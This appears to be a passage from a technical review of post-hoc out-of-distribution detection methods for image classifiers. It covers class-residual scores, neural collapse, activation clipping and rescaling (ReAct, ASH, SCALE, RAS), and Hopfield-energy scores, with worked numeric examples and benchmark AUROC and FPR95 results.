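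ViM was the strongest method not based on Mahalanobis distance in Müller and Hein's comparison, with an average FPR95 of 41.9%, and it slightly outperformed Mahalanobis++ on a few networks. Residual and reconstruction scores measure how much of a feature vector the main subspace does not capture. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier found that these scores were among the best on fine-tuned vision transformers at every distance from the training data.

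### CORE

The length of ViM's residual does not depend on its direction or on the predicted class. CORE, from Yang, Kim and Bahk, uses both. It splits the features along the weight vector w of the predicted class:

h∥ = ((h · w) / ‖w‖²) w

h⊥ = h − h∥

The first part, h∥, determines the predicted class's logit, apart from the constant b. The second part, h⊥, is perpendicular to w and has no effect on that logit. Yang, Kim and Bahk found that for familiar images of one class, the remainders h⊥ tend to point in a shared direction. CORE estimates this direction, m_c, by averaging the remainders of the training images of class c and scaling the average to length 1. The membership score is the cosine of the angle between a new image's remainder and the direction for its predicted class:

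S_mem(x) = (h⊥ · m_c) / ‖h⊥‖

Suppose w is (2, 0, 0) and the class's usual remainder points along (0, 1, 0). Two images with features h of (3, 4, 0) and (3, 0, 4) both give w · h = 6, so the predicted class's logit is the same for both. Their remainders, (0, 4, 0) and (0, 0, 4), both have length 4 and differ only in direction, which gives them membership scores of 1 and 0 respectively.

CORE combines this with the energy score, which it uses as a measure of confidence. The two have different scales, so it standardises each one using its mean and standard deviation over the training images, then adds them:

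S(x) = (S_energy − mean_energy) / sd_energy + (S_mem − mean_mem) / sd_mem

The detector adds the scores because they should fail on different images. The energy score fails when an unfamiliar image produces large logits, while the membership score fails when the image's remainder happens to point in the usual direction. If an unfamiliar image gets a standardised energy score of +1 but a membership score of −4, the sum is −3 and the detector can still flag it.

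Over five combinations of network and training set, the average AUROC was 0.806 for energy alone, 0.813 for membership alone and 0.849 for their sum, which had the highest average in a comparison with 16 other scores. On ViT-B/16, the three values were 0.793, 0.823 and 0.843.

Yang, Kim and Bahk argue that the two scores' errors are approximately independent because h∥ and h⊥ are perpendicular. But perpendicular vectors can still yield correlated scores, and energy also includes the logits of the other classes, which partly depend on h⊥. On familiar images, the measured correlation between the two scores ranged from 0.06 to 0.49. The highest correlation was for a WideResNet trained on CIFAR-100, which also had the largest gain over the better single score, 3.6 percentage points. Low correlation alone therefore does not explain the size of the gains.

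The sum lets one score compensate for the other, so an image with scores of +3 and −3 looks average, although the paper describes the sum as flagging an image if either score is abnormal. The paper also tests a softened minimum, which is closer to that rule but did slightly worse, with an average AUROC of 0.838.

### Neural collapse

All of these scores depend on how the training features are arranged, and long training tends to arrange them in a particular way. Papyan and colleagues described the pattern in 2020 and called it neural collapse. Kim and Yoon list its four properties:

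- The features of each class shrink onto the class mean.
- The class means, measured from the overall mean, become equally long and as far apart in angle as possible.
- Each class's weight vector lines up with its centred mean.
- The classifier ends up choosing the class with the nearest mean.

With three classes, the centred means form an equilateral triangle, and the angle between any two is 120 degrees. With K classes, the cosine of that angle is −1/(K − 1), so with a thousand classes the means are almost perpendicular. Real networks approach this state without reaching it. CORE relies on that, because if familiar features lay exactly along their class's weight vector, they would have no remainder to compare.

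Kim and Yoon use neural collapse to extend Mahalanobis++. Under collapse, a familiar image is close to one class mean and far from all the others, so its distances to the class means vary widely. For example, distances of 1, 9, 9 and 9 have a variance of 12, while distances of 6, 9, 9 and 9 have a variance of about 1.7. Their detector, MahaVar, adds a variance term to the smallest distance, and they report better results than other Mahalanobis methods on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. The supporting theory does not fully apply to ViT-B/16 on ImageNet, because a thousand equally spaced class means need at least 999 dimensions and the network's features have 768.

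Tighter clusters seem likely to make detection easier, since they leave more empty space in which novel inputs can stand out. Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025), in *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*, found evidence for this in a VGG17 network trained on 100 ImageNet classes. Across its layers, the correlation between stronger collapse and better detection was 0.77. They then built networks with a less collapsed part followed by a more collapsed one. In the VGG17 version, FPR95 was 87.6% using the first part and 65.1% using the second.

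These tests used the energy score, so they do not directly show that distance scores benefit. One comparison also fits the explanation poorly. A modified small vision transformer detected OOD images better than an ordinary one, with an FPR95 of 83.2% instead of 90.2%, even though its classes were clustered slightly less tightly by the main measure of collapse.

*Don't Collapse Your Features* (Ray, 2026) reports the opposite effect. Adding CenterLoss, a training penalty that pulls features towards their class centre, to a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 lowered the average AUROC from 0.948 to 0.937. The evidence is weak because the comparison used one training run per variant, and repeated runs with CenterLoss had a standard deviation of 0.009. The final score also came from a small network trained on house numbers and random noise, and two of the three test sets consisted of the same kinds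 of images.

A stronger argument against collapse is that the network discards features that may help detect out-of-distribution inputs. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (Yang, Kar and colleagues, 2026) examines classifiers whose training images all come from one visual domain, such as tissue slides or satellite photographs. Features that mark an image as a tissue slide do not help distinguish one kind of tissue from another, so training does little to preserve them. In six of eight datasets, the features varied substantially along about as many directions as there were classes. An image from a different domain may then differ from the training data mainly along directions in which the network has removed almost all variation.

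Mahalanobis distance magnifies differences along directions with little variation, but people often add a small constant λ to the variances to keep the matrix inverse stable, which limits the magnification. For example, with a variance of 0.0001, a deviation of 0.05 contributes 25 to the squared distance without λ, but only about 0.25 with λ = 0.01.

Yang, Kar and colleagues counteracted the flattening by training ResNet-50 classifiers with guidance from DINOv2, a network trained on far more varied images. Averaged over the datasets, FPR95 on images from other domains fell by 11.6 points for Mahalanobis distance, 10.8 for ViM and 12.9 for k-NN. The guidance also added new visual knowledge, so undoing the collapse may not explain all of the improvement. *Breaking Semantic Hegemony* (2026) similarly argues that detectors miss simple geometric structures because variation is concentrated in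 a few directions.

The results conflict partly because the tests differ. Tight clusters help if novel inputs still land outside them, but the training that tightens them can also erase the features that would have kept those inputs apart. The choice of score also matters. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier found that scores based on class means or decision boundaries did better on strongly collapsed networks, while gradient and reconstruction scores did better on weakly collapsed ones. They did not vary collapse independently of other aspects of training, so the association may not be causal.

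### Training data and storage

Mahalanobis distance and CORE need a labelled sample of familiar images, while k-NN and ViM can use an unlabelled one. Yang, Kim and Bahk measured how much the size of this sample affects detection. The table gives their AUROC values for ViT-B/16, averaged over eight OOD datasets, using either 1% of the ImageNet training images (about 13 per class) or all of them. The storage figures are for a ResNet-50.

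| Score | AUROC, 1% of images | AUROC, all images | Storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORE | 0.843 | 0.851 | 8 MB |
| Mahalanobis++ | 0.841 | 0.848 | 32 MB |
| ViM | 0.774 | 0.781 | 8 MB |
| k-NN | 0.448 | 0.778 | 105 MB with 1% of images, about 10 GB with all |

CORE needs little data because it estimates only one direction per class, whereas a covariance matrix is harder to estimate. Deviations of N images from K class means span at most N − K directions, so a ResNet-50 with 2,048 feature dimensions and a thousand classes needs at least 3,048 images before V can be inverted. Just above that number, some estimated variances are far too small by chance, and dividing by them inflates distances along arbitrary directions. The constant λ reduces this problem but also hides real differences along those directions. With about 12,800 images, Mahalanobis++ had an AUROC of 0.825 on the ResNet-50, a modest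 drop from 0.839 with the full training set.

For k-NN, the main burden is the stored data. Searching 1% of the ImageNet features took 0.34 milliseconds per image, compared with about 0.01 for Mahalanobis distance and less than 0.001 for CORE. Yahiaoui and colleagues point out that the stored data cannot be reduced to a fixed-size summary, and that the search index needs maintenance as the reference data change. As a compromise, they propose grouping each class's training images into clusters and keeping only the lowest and highest value of each monitored activation in each cluster. A new image's score depends on how many of its activations fall outside these ranges in the best-fitting cluster of its predicted class.

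## Clipping, pruning and rescaling activations

Activation shaping clips, prunes or rescales an input's features, runs the classifier's last layer on the result, and computes an ordinary score, usually energy, from the new logits. The system can still predict the label from the original features, so classification accuracy need not change. Feature-based detectors instead measure where an input's features lie, without changing them.

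The approach goes back to 2021, when Sun and colleagues reported that unfamiliar inputs tend to activate a few units very strongly in networks whose penultimate layer follows a ReLU. If the predicted class has large positive weights on those units, its logit also becomes large, and the input gets a high energy score when it should get a low one.

### ReAct, DICE, ASH and SCALE

ReAct, the method Sun and colleagues built on this observation, caps every activation at a constant b:

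ãⱼ = min(aⱼ, b)

The cap is a percentile, such as the 90th, of the activations that training images produce. Familiar inputs rarely produce activations above it, so clipping has little effect on them.

DICE (2022) edits the last layer's weights instead. It multiplies each weight by the activation it acts on and averages this product over training images. It then keeps the weights with the largest averages and sets the rest to zero, so a highly active unit affects a class's score only if it usually contributes to that class.

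ASH, from 2023, takes its threshold from the input itself. It finds the p-th percentile of the input's own activations and sets everything below it to zero. The version called ASH-P leaves the surviving activations alone, ASH-B gives them all the same value, and ASH-S multiplies them by a factor exp(r). SCALE, which Xu and colleagues introduced in 2024, skips the pruning and multiplies every activation by that factor:

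r = Q / Qₚ

ãⱼ = exp(r) · aⱼ

Here Q is the sum of all the activations and Qₚ is the sum of those above the p-th percentile. The ratio is large when many units share the activation and close to 1 when a few units hold nearly all of it. Suppose a network has ten penultimate units and p is 80, so that two units lie above the percentile:

| | Spread-out input | Concentrated input |
|---|---|---|
| Features | 3, 3, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 1, 1 | 9, 7, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
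| Q | 20 | 20 |
| Qₚ | 6 | 16 |
| r | 3.33 | 1.25 |
| exp(r) | 28.0 | 3.5 |

Both inputs have the same total activation, but SCALE multiplies the features of the spread-out input by a factor eight times as large. If each input has a top logit of 2 and the last layer's biases are zero, scaling raises the top logit to 56 for the spread-out input and 7 for the other.

For the same two inputs, ReAct with a cap of 3 leaves the spread-out input unchanged and reduces the concentrated one's total activation from 20 to 10. Pruning alone has the wrong effect, because ASH-P reduces the spread-out input's total from 20 to 6 but the concentrated one's only from 20 to 16. ASH-S reverses this order by rescaling the remaining activations, which raises the total to 168 for the spread-out input and 56 for the concentrated one.

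Scaling also makes the energy score depend more on the top logit, because large factors widen the gaps between logits until the other classes contribute almost nothing to the sum of exponentials. Kim, Yoon and Jin measured this on a ResNet-50 in *Anti-Coherence Regularized Absolute Scaling for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026). Before scaling, the top logit made up on average 97.6% of the energy score for ImageNet images and 92.3% for OOD images. After scaling, it made up at least 99.9% for both. SCALE with energy is therefore nearly the same as the top logit multiplied by exp(r).

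### When unfamiliar inputs are not the concentrated ones

SCALE raises the scores of in-distribution inputs above those of OOD inputs only if in-distribution activations are more evenly spread than OOD activations. Its theory models activations as a Gaussian distribution with negative values set to zero. A suitable percentile then exists whenever the mean activation divided by the standard deviation is higher for in-distribution inputs than for OOD inputs. If this ratio is lower for in-distribution inputs, pruning should improve detection and scaling should worsen it.

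Guglielmo and Masana checked this condition on the four main setups of the OpenOOD benchmark, all of which use networks with non-negative penultimate activations. The condition failed in three of them. With a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, OOD inputs had weaker top activations and stronger low activations than familiar inputs, the opposite of what happened with a ResNet-50 on ImageNet.

Their AUROC results, averaged over near-OOD and far-OOD sets, differ accordingly. The last column is for a vision transformer, whose activations can be negative.

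| Method | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | ImageNet, ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy alone | 0.840 | 0.900 | 0.724 |
| ReAct | 0.872 | 0.893 | 0.791 |
| DICE | 0.838 | 0.823 | 0.755 |
| ASH-P | 0.854 | 0.895 | 0.223 |
| ASH-S | 0.897 | 0.829 | 0.227 |
| SCALE | 0.904 | 0.852 | 0.686 |

On CIFAR-10, all of these methods did worse than energy alone, even though Guglielmo and Masana had tuned the methods' settings on held-out OOD images. But the condition predicts success poorly. SCALE beat energy in three of the four setups, which must include at least two where the condition fails. Tuning may explain this, because a ratio that favours OOD inputs at most percentiles can still favour familiar inputs at a few, and tuning can select one of those.

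DICE's result on ImageNet also depends on the test images. *Catalyst* (Hassan, Ngo and colleagues, 2026) tested a ResNet-50 on four OOD datasets. Two of these, one of plants and animals and one of textures, are also among the five used for the ImageNet columns above, but the other two contain scenes. DICE reduced the average FPR95 over the four from 57.5% to 35.7%, although ReAct reached 30.8% and SCALE 21.9%.

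### Why negative activations break the ratio

With non-negative activations, Qₚ can't exceed Q, so r is at least 1. If activations can be negative, positive and negative values cancel in the sum, and Q can be close to zero or negative. Layer normalisation makes this problem severe because it makes each input's activations sum to zero before applying its learned gain and bias, so Q depends mostly on the gain and bias.

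Changing some signs in the earlier example is enough to reverse the result:

- The spread-out input becomes 3, 3, 2, 2, 2, −2, −2, −2, −1, −1. Now Q is 4 and Qₚ is still 6, so r is 0.67 and the factor is 1.9.
- The concentrated input becomes 9, 7, 1, 1, −1, −1, 0, 0, 0, 0. Now Q and Qₚ are both 16, so r is 1 and the factor is 2.7.

The concentrated input now gets the larger factor. Kim and colleagues found the same kind of failure in the vision transformers ViT-B/16 and Swin-B, where r no longer separated familiar from OOD images and was sometimes higher for the OOD images.

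Cancellation doesn't explain every failure on transformers. ASH-P doesn't compute r, yet its AUROC on ViT-B/16 was 0.223, far worse than chance. A likelier cause is that pruning removes all the negative activations and keeps the largest positive ones. Kim and colleagues observed that OOD images produce more extreme positive and negative activations in these networks, so the activations that remain after pruning would be largest for OOD images, which should score low. ReAct caps those large values, and it outperformed the energy score on ViT-B/16.

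### The absolute-value repair

Djurisic and colleagues proposed in 2025 setting negative activations to zero before computing the factor. In the example, r becomes 12/6 and 18/16, and the factors become 7.4 and 3.1. The order is right again, but the calculation ignores the negative activations.

Kim and colleagues use absolute values instead:

r_abs = Σ |aⱼ| / Σ |aⱼ|, where the lower sum includes only units whose |aⱼ| is above the p-th percentile of the absolute values

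In the example, this restores the original sums of 20, 6 and 16, and so the original factors of 28.0 and 3.5. The network still multiplies the signed features by the factor. For a network with only non-negative activations, the formula gives the same result as SCALE.

Their second change concerns the predicted class's logit. Each unit adds wⱼaⱼ to it, and this product is negative when the weight and the activation have opposite signs. Write C₊ for the sum of the positive products and C₋ for the total size of the negative ones. Apart from the constant, the logit is C₊ − C₋. Anti-coherence is the share of the evidence that counts against the predicted class:

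A = C₋ / (C₊ + C₋)

r_anti = r_abs − λA

Suppose two inputs both have a logit of 8. For the first, C₊ is 9 and C₋ is 1, so A is 0.1. For the second, C₊ is 20 and C₋ is 12, so A is 0.375. If r_abs is 2 for both and λ is 4, the exponents become 1.6 and 0.5, and the scaled logits are about 40 and 13. The detector therefore gives the second input, which has more conflicting evidence, a lower familiarity score. Computing A requires only the input's features and the classifier's weights, not training images. Kim and colleagues found that A tended to be higher for OOD images on all the networks they plotted, including those with a ReLU.

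The table gives the AUROC after each change, averaged over two near-OOD and three far-OOD datasets with ImageNet as the familiar data. ConvNeXt and EfficientNet are convolutional networks that allow negative activations, and the other networks listed below ResNet-50 are vision transformers.

| Network | Energy | SCALE | Negatives set to zero | Absolute values | Absolute values and anti-coherence |
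|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.837 | 0.902 | 0.902 | 0.902 | 0.907 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.721 | 0.683 | 0.787 | 0.816 | 0.829 |
| SwinV2-B | 0.728 | 0.512 | 0.767 | 0.811 | 0.851 |
| DeiT3-B | 0.777 | 0.805 | 0.802 | 0.805 | 0.834 |
| BEiTv2-B | 0.787 | 0.668 | 0.754 | 0.812 | 0.860 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 0.576 | 0.643 | 0.796 | 0.815 | 0.863 |
| EfficientNet-B1 | 0.666 | 0.508 | 0.673 | 0.809 | 0.825 |

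On SwinV2-B, SCALE was barely better than chance, and taking absolute values alone raised its AUROC by 30 percentage points. DeiT3-B was the only network whose AUROC did not change, although its FPR95 fell from 65.1% to 62.5%. Anti-coherence then improved the AUROC of every network, but on ViT-B/16 it raised FPR95 from 61.1% to 63.2%, so a system using that threshold would accept slightly more OOD images.

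The best value of the weight λ depends on the network. On four networks with many negative activations, AUROC rose with λ and then levelled off. On EfficientNet-B1 and MobileNetV2, where most activations are positive, it peaked at a moderate λ and then declined. With CIFAR-100 as the in-distribution data, the method did worse than several simpler ones.

The repair makes activation shaping usable again on these networks, but Mahalanobis distance had a higher AUROC on all seven networks with negative activations in the study. Mahalanobis distance does, however, need labelled training images.

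### Information lost in pooling

The methods above all use features that global average pooling has reduced to one mean per feature map. Two maps with the same mean can look very different. *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Neural Activation Prior* (Wan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) shows a familiar and an unfamiliar image for which the same channel had a mean of 1.15. The channel responded strongly in one small region of the familiar image and weakly in many places in the unfamiliar one.

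Their explanation is that each channel detects a particular pattern, and a few positions respond strongly when that pattern is present. An unfamiliar image may lack the pattern but still cause weak activity over the whole map. This is compatible with the observation behind ReAct, which concerns differences between channels after averaging. For example, a texture that fills the image could give a channel a high mean without any strong peak.

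The Neural Activation Prior score compares the maximum of each map with its mean, squares the ratio and averages over the C channels:

S_NAP(x) = (1/C) Σⱼ [maxⱼ / (meanⱼ + ε)]²

A 7 by 7 map with the value 1 at every position has the same mean, 1, as a map with the value 10 at four positions and 0.2 at the remaining 45. With ε = 1, the value that Wan and colleagues use, the first map contributes 0.25 to the score and the second contributes 25. They describe ε as a constant for numerical stability, but at this size it also makes the score depend on how strong the activations are. Dividing every value in the second map by 10 leaves the ratio of maximum to mean unchanged but cuts the contribution from 25 to 0.83.

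Wan and colleagues multiply their score by an existing one, after raising each to a power that controls its weight. They choose the weights using noisy and blurred copies of familiar images, so they need no real OOD data. On a MobileNetV2 trained on ImageNet, combining their score with energy cut the average FPR95 from 62.4% to 34.1%. Much of the gain came from textures, where FPR95 fell from 58.1% to 11.7%, as the explanation predicts. Vision transformers don't pool feature maps, so for them the score uses the largest attention weight from the class token to any token in the last block. On ViT-B/16, combining this score with energy reduced FPR95 from 67.4% to 59.9%.

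Catalyst, from Hassan and colleagues, also reads the maps before pooling. It takes one statistic from each map (the mean, the standard deviation or the maximum), caps it at c, adds up the results, and multiplies an existing score by the total:

γ(x) = Σⱼ min(fⱼ, c)

S_new(x) = γ(x) · S(x)

The gains are large on far-OOD images. With a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the best combination of Catalyst and ReAct had an FPR95 of 17.0%, compared with 21.9% for SCALE. The 22% improvement in the paper's abstract is this reduction relative to SCALE's FPR95.

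Some of these gains come from information that survives pooling, because one of the three statistics, the channel means, is identical to the penultimate features. On ImageNet with a ResNet-50, Catalyst reduced energy's FPR95 from 57.5% to 28.4% using means and to 29.9% using maxima, so the statistics that pooling discards added nothing there. They mattered more on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, where FPR95 was 24.9% with means and 16.6% with maxima.

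Hassan and colleagues tested Catalyst only on convolutional networks. In their near-OOD test, where a CIFAR-10 classifier had to flag CIFAR-100 images as unfamiliar, Catalyst was only marginally better than SCALE. They suggest that similar images produce similar feature maps, in which case the extra statistics would be of little help in telling them apart.

### Shifting activations to a reference profile

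Ranked Activation Shift (RAS), from Guglielmo and Masana, can raise or lower activations, whereas ReAct only lowers them and SCALE, on a ReLU network, only raises them. RAS first sorts the activations of each training image from largest to smallest and averages the sorted lists, which gives a typical value for each rank. It then replaces each activation of a new input with the typical value for its rank.

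Suppose the reference profile is 6, 3, 1 and a new input has the features 2, 9, 0.5. The second unit is the largest, so it becomes 6. The first becomes 3 and the third becomes 1, giving 3, 6, 1. After this step, inputs differ only in which units hold the values 6, 3 and 1, so the logits depend on whether the order of the units matches the weights of some class.

RAS doesn't sum the activations, so negative values cause no special difficulty, and it has no percentile or cap to tune. A small sample of unlabelled familiar images is enough to build the profile. In the tests from the earlier table, its AUROC was 0.902 on CIFAR-10 and 0.815 on ViT-B/16, the highest of the shaping methods. On the ResNet-50 it was 0.866, well below SCALE's 0.904. Running the classifier on the shifted features barely changed its accuracy, which fell from 76.17% to 76.04% on the ResNet-50.

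Guglielmo and Masana also tested raising the activations that were too low and lowering those that were too high separately. On ImageNet, raising alone improved the energy score's average AUROC by 2.2 percentage points, lowering alone by 2.0, and both together by 2.9. Suppressing strong activations therefore accounts for only part of the improvement. On CIFAR-10, however, lowering alone gained 1.5 points, while the full method gained only 0.2, with losses on handwritten digits and house numbers.

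The ImageNet gain came from energy scores varying less within each group, which reduced the overlap between the scores of familiar and OOD images. The standard deviation fell from 4.4 to 3.1 for familiar images and from 2.5 to 1.9 for OOD images. The overlap decreased even though the gap between the two groups' mean scores shrank from 4.9 to 4.4.

The same shift can also improve a distance-based score. On a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100, Mahalanobis distance had an FPR95 of 79.5%. Normalising feature length reduced it to 72.9%, and RAS reduced it to 50.0%.

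### Different directions for near-OOD and far-OOD inputs

Shaping methods depend on the size of individual activations, so they can treat two inputs differently even when the classifier gives both the same output. This can happen when the inputs' activations differ only along directions that the last layer ignores, and one has an unusually large activation that the other lacks.

*Activation Subspaces for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Zöngür, Hesse and Roth, 2025) introduces ActSub, which applies a singular value decomposition to the last layer's weight matrix W. The decomposition gives perpendicular directions in feature space, ordered by how strongly movement along each one changes the logits. ActSub splits the features into a decisive part, along the most influential directions, and an insignificant part, along the rest. It sets the boundary so that the two parts have about the same average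 length on training images.

ActSub scores the decisive part with SCALE and energy, and the insignificant part by its angle to the most similar images in a 10% sample of the training data. Zöngür and colleagues argue that training for classification pushes unfamiliar inputs towards the known classes along decisive directions but barely affects the insignificant directions, so differences between inputs remain there. The final score is the product of the two scores, with a tuned exponent on the energy term.

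Their AUROC results for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet differ sharply between near-OOD and far-OOD images:

| Score | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
|---|---|---|
| SCALE on all features | 0.814 | 0.965 |
| SCALE on the decisive part | 0.849 | 0.936 |
| Similarity on all features | 0.718 | 0.878 |
| Similarity on the insignificant part | 0.675 | 0.927 |
| ActSub, combining the two parts | 0.842 | 0.970 |

Restricting SCALE to the decisive part improved detection of near-OOD images but worsened it for far-OOD images. Restricting the similarity score to the insignificant part had the opposite effect. This makes sense if near-OOD images look mostly like the training data, so that the useful differences are in the features that tell classes apart.

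Zöngür and colleagues also tried removing only the directions that have no effect on the logits. SCALE's results barely changed, at 0.817 for near-OOD and 0.964 for far-OOD. Both the gain and the loss in the table must therefore come mainly from directions with a small effect. One of these directions raises all the logits together, which changes the energy score but not the softmax probabilities. This may be why the energy score detects far-OOD images less well when ActSub removes that direction.

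### Deriving the best shape

The rules in ReAct, ASH and SCALE came largely from trial and error. *Towards Optimal Feature-Shaping Methods for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) takes a more systematic approach. It defines what a good shaping function should achieve and solves for that function, considering only functions that apply the same rule to every unit and use only that unit's activation.

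They divide the range of activations into K = 100 intervals. For each input, Iₖ is the amount that units with activations in interval k contribute to the top logit. A shaping function multiplies all activations in interval k by a number θₖ, so the new top logit is Σₖ θₖIₖ, assuming that the same class stays on top. The best θ makes the average top logit of familiar inputs exceed that of OOD inputs by as much as possible:

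maximise Σₖ θₖ (E_ID[Iₖ] − E_OOD[Iₖ]), with the length of θ fixed at √K

Fixing the length of θ prevents the trivial solution of making θ arbitrarily large. The maximum occurs when θ points in the same direction as the difference between the two averages.

Suppose the low, middle and high activation intervals contribute 2, 5 and 3 to the top logit on average for familiar inputs, and 3, 3 and 4 for OOD inputs. The average top logit is 10 in both cases, so it doesn't separate the two groups on average. Subtracting the OOD contributions from the familiar ones gives (−1, 2, −1), which is rescaled to θ = (−0.71, 1.41, −0.71). After shaping, the average top logit is 3.5 for familiar inputs and −0.7 for OOD inputs.

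For a ResNet-50 with ImageNet as the in-distribution data and a collection of plants and animals as the far-OOD data, the solution was much like ReAct and related methods in that it reduced the influence of large activations. It also reversed the sign of small activations, which VRA, a variant of ReAct, sets to zero.

The calculation needs the average for OOD inputs, which nobody knows in advance. Zhao and colleagues propose omitting that term and making θ proportional to E_ID[I]. They reason that the OOD term would barely change the direction of θ, because OOD inputs similar to the training data have an average in nearly the same direction as E_ID[I], while very different OOD inputs have small logits and therefore a small average.

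This reasoning is weakest for near-OOD inputs. If the two averages are almost equal, their difference can point in any direction, and the best θ depends on that direction. In the three-interval example, omitting the OOD term gives θ = (0.56, 1.40, 0.84) and average top logits of 10.7 and 9.3, a gap of 1.4 instead of 4.2. The objective also depends only on averages, whereas RAS's gain on ImageNet came from reducing the spread of the scores. However, Zhao and colleagues found that the function they obtained without OOD data was close to the one they had fitted using the plants and animals.

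Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection*, take the opposite course and make the assumption about OOD inputs explicit. Their framework, first published in 2025, treats the shaped activation Z̃ as a random variable that depends on the original activation Z. They minimise

L = −D + α [I(Z; Z̃) − β I(Z̃; Y)]

D measures how far apart the distributions of Z̃ are for familiar and OOD inputs, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence summed over both directions. I is mutual information, which measures how much one variable reveals about another, and Y records whether the input is OOD. The term in brackets favors a shaped activation that keeps information about Y while discarding as much else about the original activation as possible. A larger α gives this term more weight.

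To make the problem solvable, Mondal and colleagues treat the units as independent and the activations of familiar inputs as Gaussian. They then try several distributions for the OOD activations:

- If OOD activations are also Gaussian, the average shaped value first rises with the original activation. For large activations it levels off when α is high, as in ReAct, and falls when α is low, as in the function of Zhao and colleagues.
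- If OOD activations follow a Laplace distribution, which produces extreme values more often, the best function sets small activations to zero and limits large ones. VRA does the same, and ASH also removes small activations.

On this account, the established methods suit different kinds of unfamiliar input. A reshaping that works for one OOD distribution may be wrong for another, and none helps against every possible distribution.

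Mondal and colleagues base a detector on this theory, using a function made of three straight segments that can approximate all the solutions above. They tune its seven parameters on familiar and OOD validation images. On the OpenOOD tests for a ResNet-50, the detector's average AUROC was 0.890, compared with 0.887 for ASH and 0.872 for ReAct. They did not include SCALE in the comparison, for which Guglielmo and Masana report 0.904 on the same five datasets.

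Tuning makes the method depend on OOD examples again. For ImageNet, Mondal and colleagues followed the benchmark's protocol and used 1,763 images from OpenImage-O, which also supplies one of the five test sets. In a separate comparison, they tuned on pure noise images instead of real photographs and tested on eight OOD datasets. The flexible shape still had a slightly lower FPR95 on the ResNet-50, at 35.8%, than VRA (38.0%) or the function of Zhao and colleagues (39.8%).

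## Using attention in the score

Activation shaping works best on networks whose features are never negative, which excludes most transformers. Other detectors use attention, the weighted average that passes information between a transformer's tokens.

Some detectors apply the attention formula outside the network, to compare an input with stored training data or to summarise its tokens. Others switch off part of the network's own attention, or use the attention weights as evidence of whether an input is out-of-distribution. None of the approaches in the table retrains the network, but their other requirements differ.

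| Use of attention | Extra data or fitting | Tested on |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing features with stored patterns | The average features of each class, from labelled training images | Image classifiers |
| Pooling tokens with learned queries | A short training run for the queries, on up to 100,000 familiar inputs in the main tests | A text summariser, a translator and an audio classifier |
| Switching off attention heads | A random search for good combinations, using familiar documents | Document classifiers |
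| Using attention weights as evidence | Settings for combining the weights with another score | An image classifier |

### Attention as memory lookup

A Hopfield network is a model of memory that stores a set of patterns and, given an input, moves step by step towards one of them. Hofmann, Schmid and colleagues (2024), in *Energy-based Hopfield Boosting for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, explain that in modern versions each step is the same calculation as attention. The current state v is the query, and the stored patterns xᵢ are both keys and values:

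v_new = Σᵢ aᵢxᵢ, where aᵢ = exp(β xᵢ · v) / Σₘ exp(β xₘ · v)

The constant β controls how strongly the weights favour the most similar pattern. The steps move the state downhill on an energy function:

E(v) = −(1/β) log Σᵢ exp(β xᵢ · v) + ½‖v‖² + constant

The energy is low when v is similar to at least one stored pattern. Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2023), in a paper on memorising patterns from the training data, turned this into a detector. The stored patterns are the penultimate features sᵢ of training images from the predicted class. The detector drops the last two terms and sets β to 1. With the sign reversed so that higher means more familiar, the score is

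S_MHE(x) = log Σᵢ exp(sᵢ · h)

This has the same form as the ordinary energy score, except that stored training features replace the classifier's weight vectors. The simplified Hopfield energy (SHE) goes further and keeps only the mean training features μ_c of each class:

S_SHE(x) = μ_c · h, where c is the predicted class

SHE approximates the full score, up to a constant, when the similarities are small. It has no settings to tune and needs only one dot product per image.

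Averaging the patterns loses some information. Suppose a class has two stored patterns, (3, 0) and (0, 3), with mean (1.5, 1.5). An input with features (2, 0) points in the same direction as the first pattern, while (1, 1) lies between the two. The full score is 6.0 for (2, 0) and 3.7 for (1, 1), but SHE gives both a score of 3.

SHE also depends on the length of the feature vector, since doubling h doubles the score. This helps if unfamiliar images produce short vectors and hurts if they produce long ones. Unlike Mahalanobis distance, SHE doesn't account for how much the features of familiar images vary along each direction.

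*Rectified Lagrangian for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Modern Hopfield Networks* (Moriai, Inoue et al., 2025) compared these scores using the same trained classifiers. With CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-18, the average FPR95 over nine OOD datasets was 15.3% for the energy score and 7.4% for both Hopfield scores. With CIFAR-100 and a WideResNet, it was 70.7% for energy and about 36% for both Hopfield scores. Using one mean per class therefore made almost no difference to FPR95.

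The CIFAR-100 average combines very different results. SHE's FPR95 was about 10% on two collections of scenes but 62% on TinyImageNet, which contains many kinds of objects.

SHE's advantage is less consistent on transformers. *Sparsity as a Key* (Oh, Shin and Kim, 2026) reports AUROCs for ImageNet classifiers, averaged over two near-OOD and three far-OOD datasets. On ViT-B/16, SHE scored 0.859, compared with 0.810 for maximum softmax probability and 0.872 for Mahalanobis distance. On a Swin Transformer, SHE scored 0.846 and maximum softmax probability scored 0.845.

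### The objection that every input reaches a stored pattern

Moriai and colleagues object that the Hopfield scores do not fit the theory behind them. A Hopfield network eventually moves every input to a state associated with its stored patterns, even if the input resembles none of them. If all the patterns come from familiar images, the network has no state to represent unfamiliar ones.

The two stored patterns from the earlier example show the effect. An input at (2, 0) starts with a score of 6.0, and a weaker one at (1, 0.5) starts with 3.2. After two steps of the network with β = 1, both are very close to (3, 0), with scores of 9.00 and 8.97. Moriai and colleagues observed the same convergence in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. Familiar and unfamiliar images had different energies at the start but were almost impossible to tell apart after four steps.

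In practice, detectors compute the score at the start and never run the steps, so the objection does not affect their published results. It would matter in a system that retrieves a stored pattern and then scores the result.

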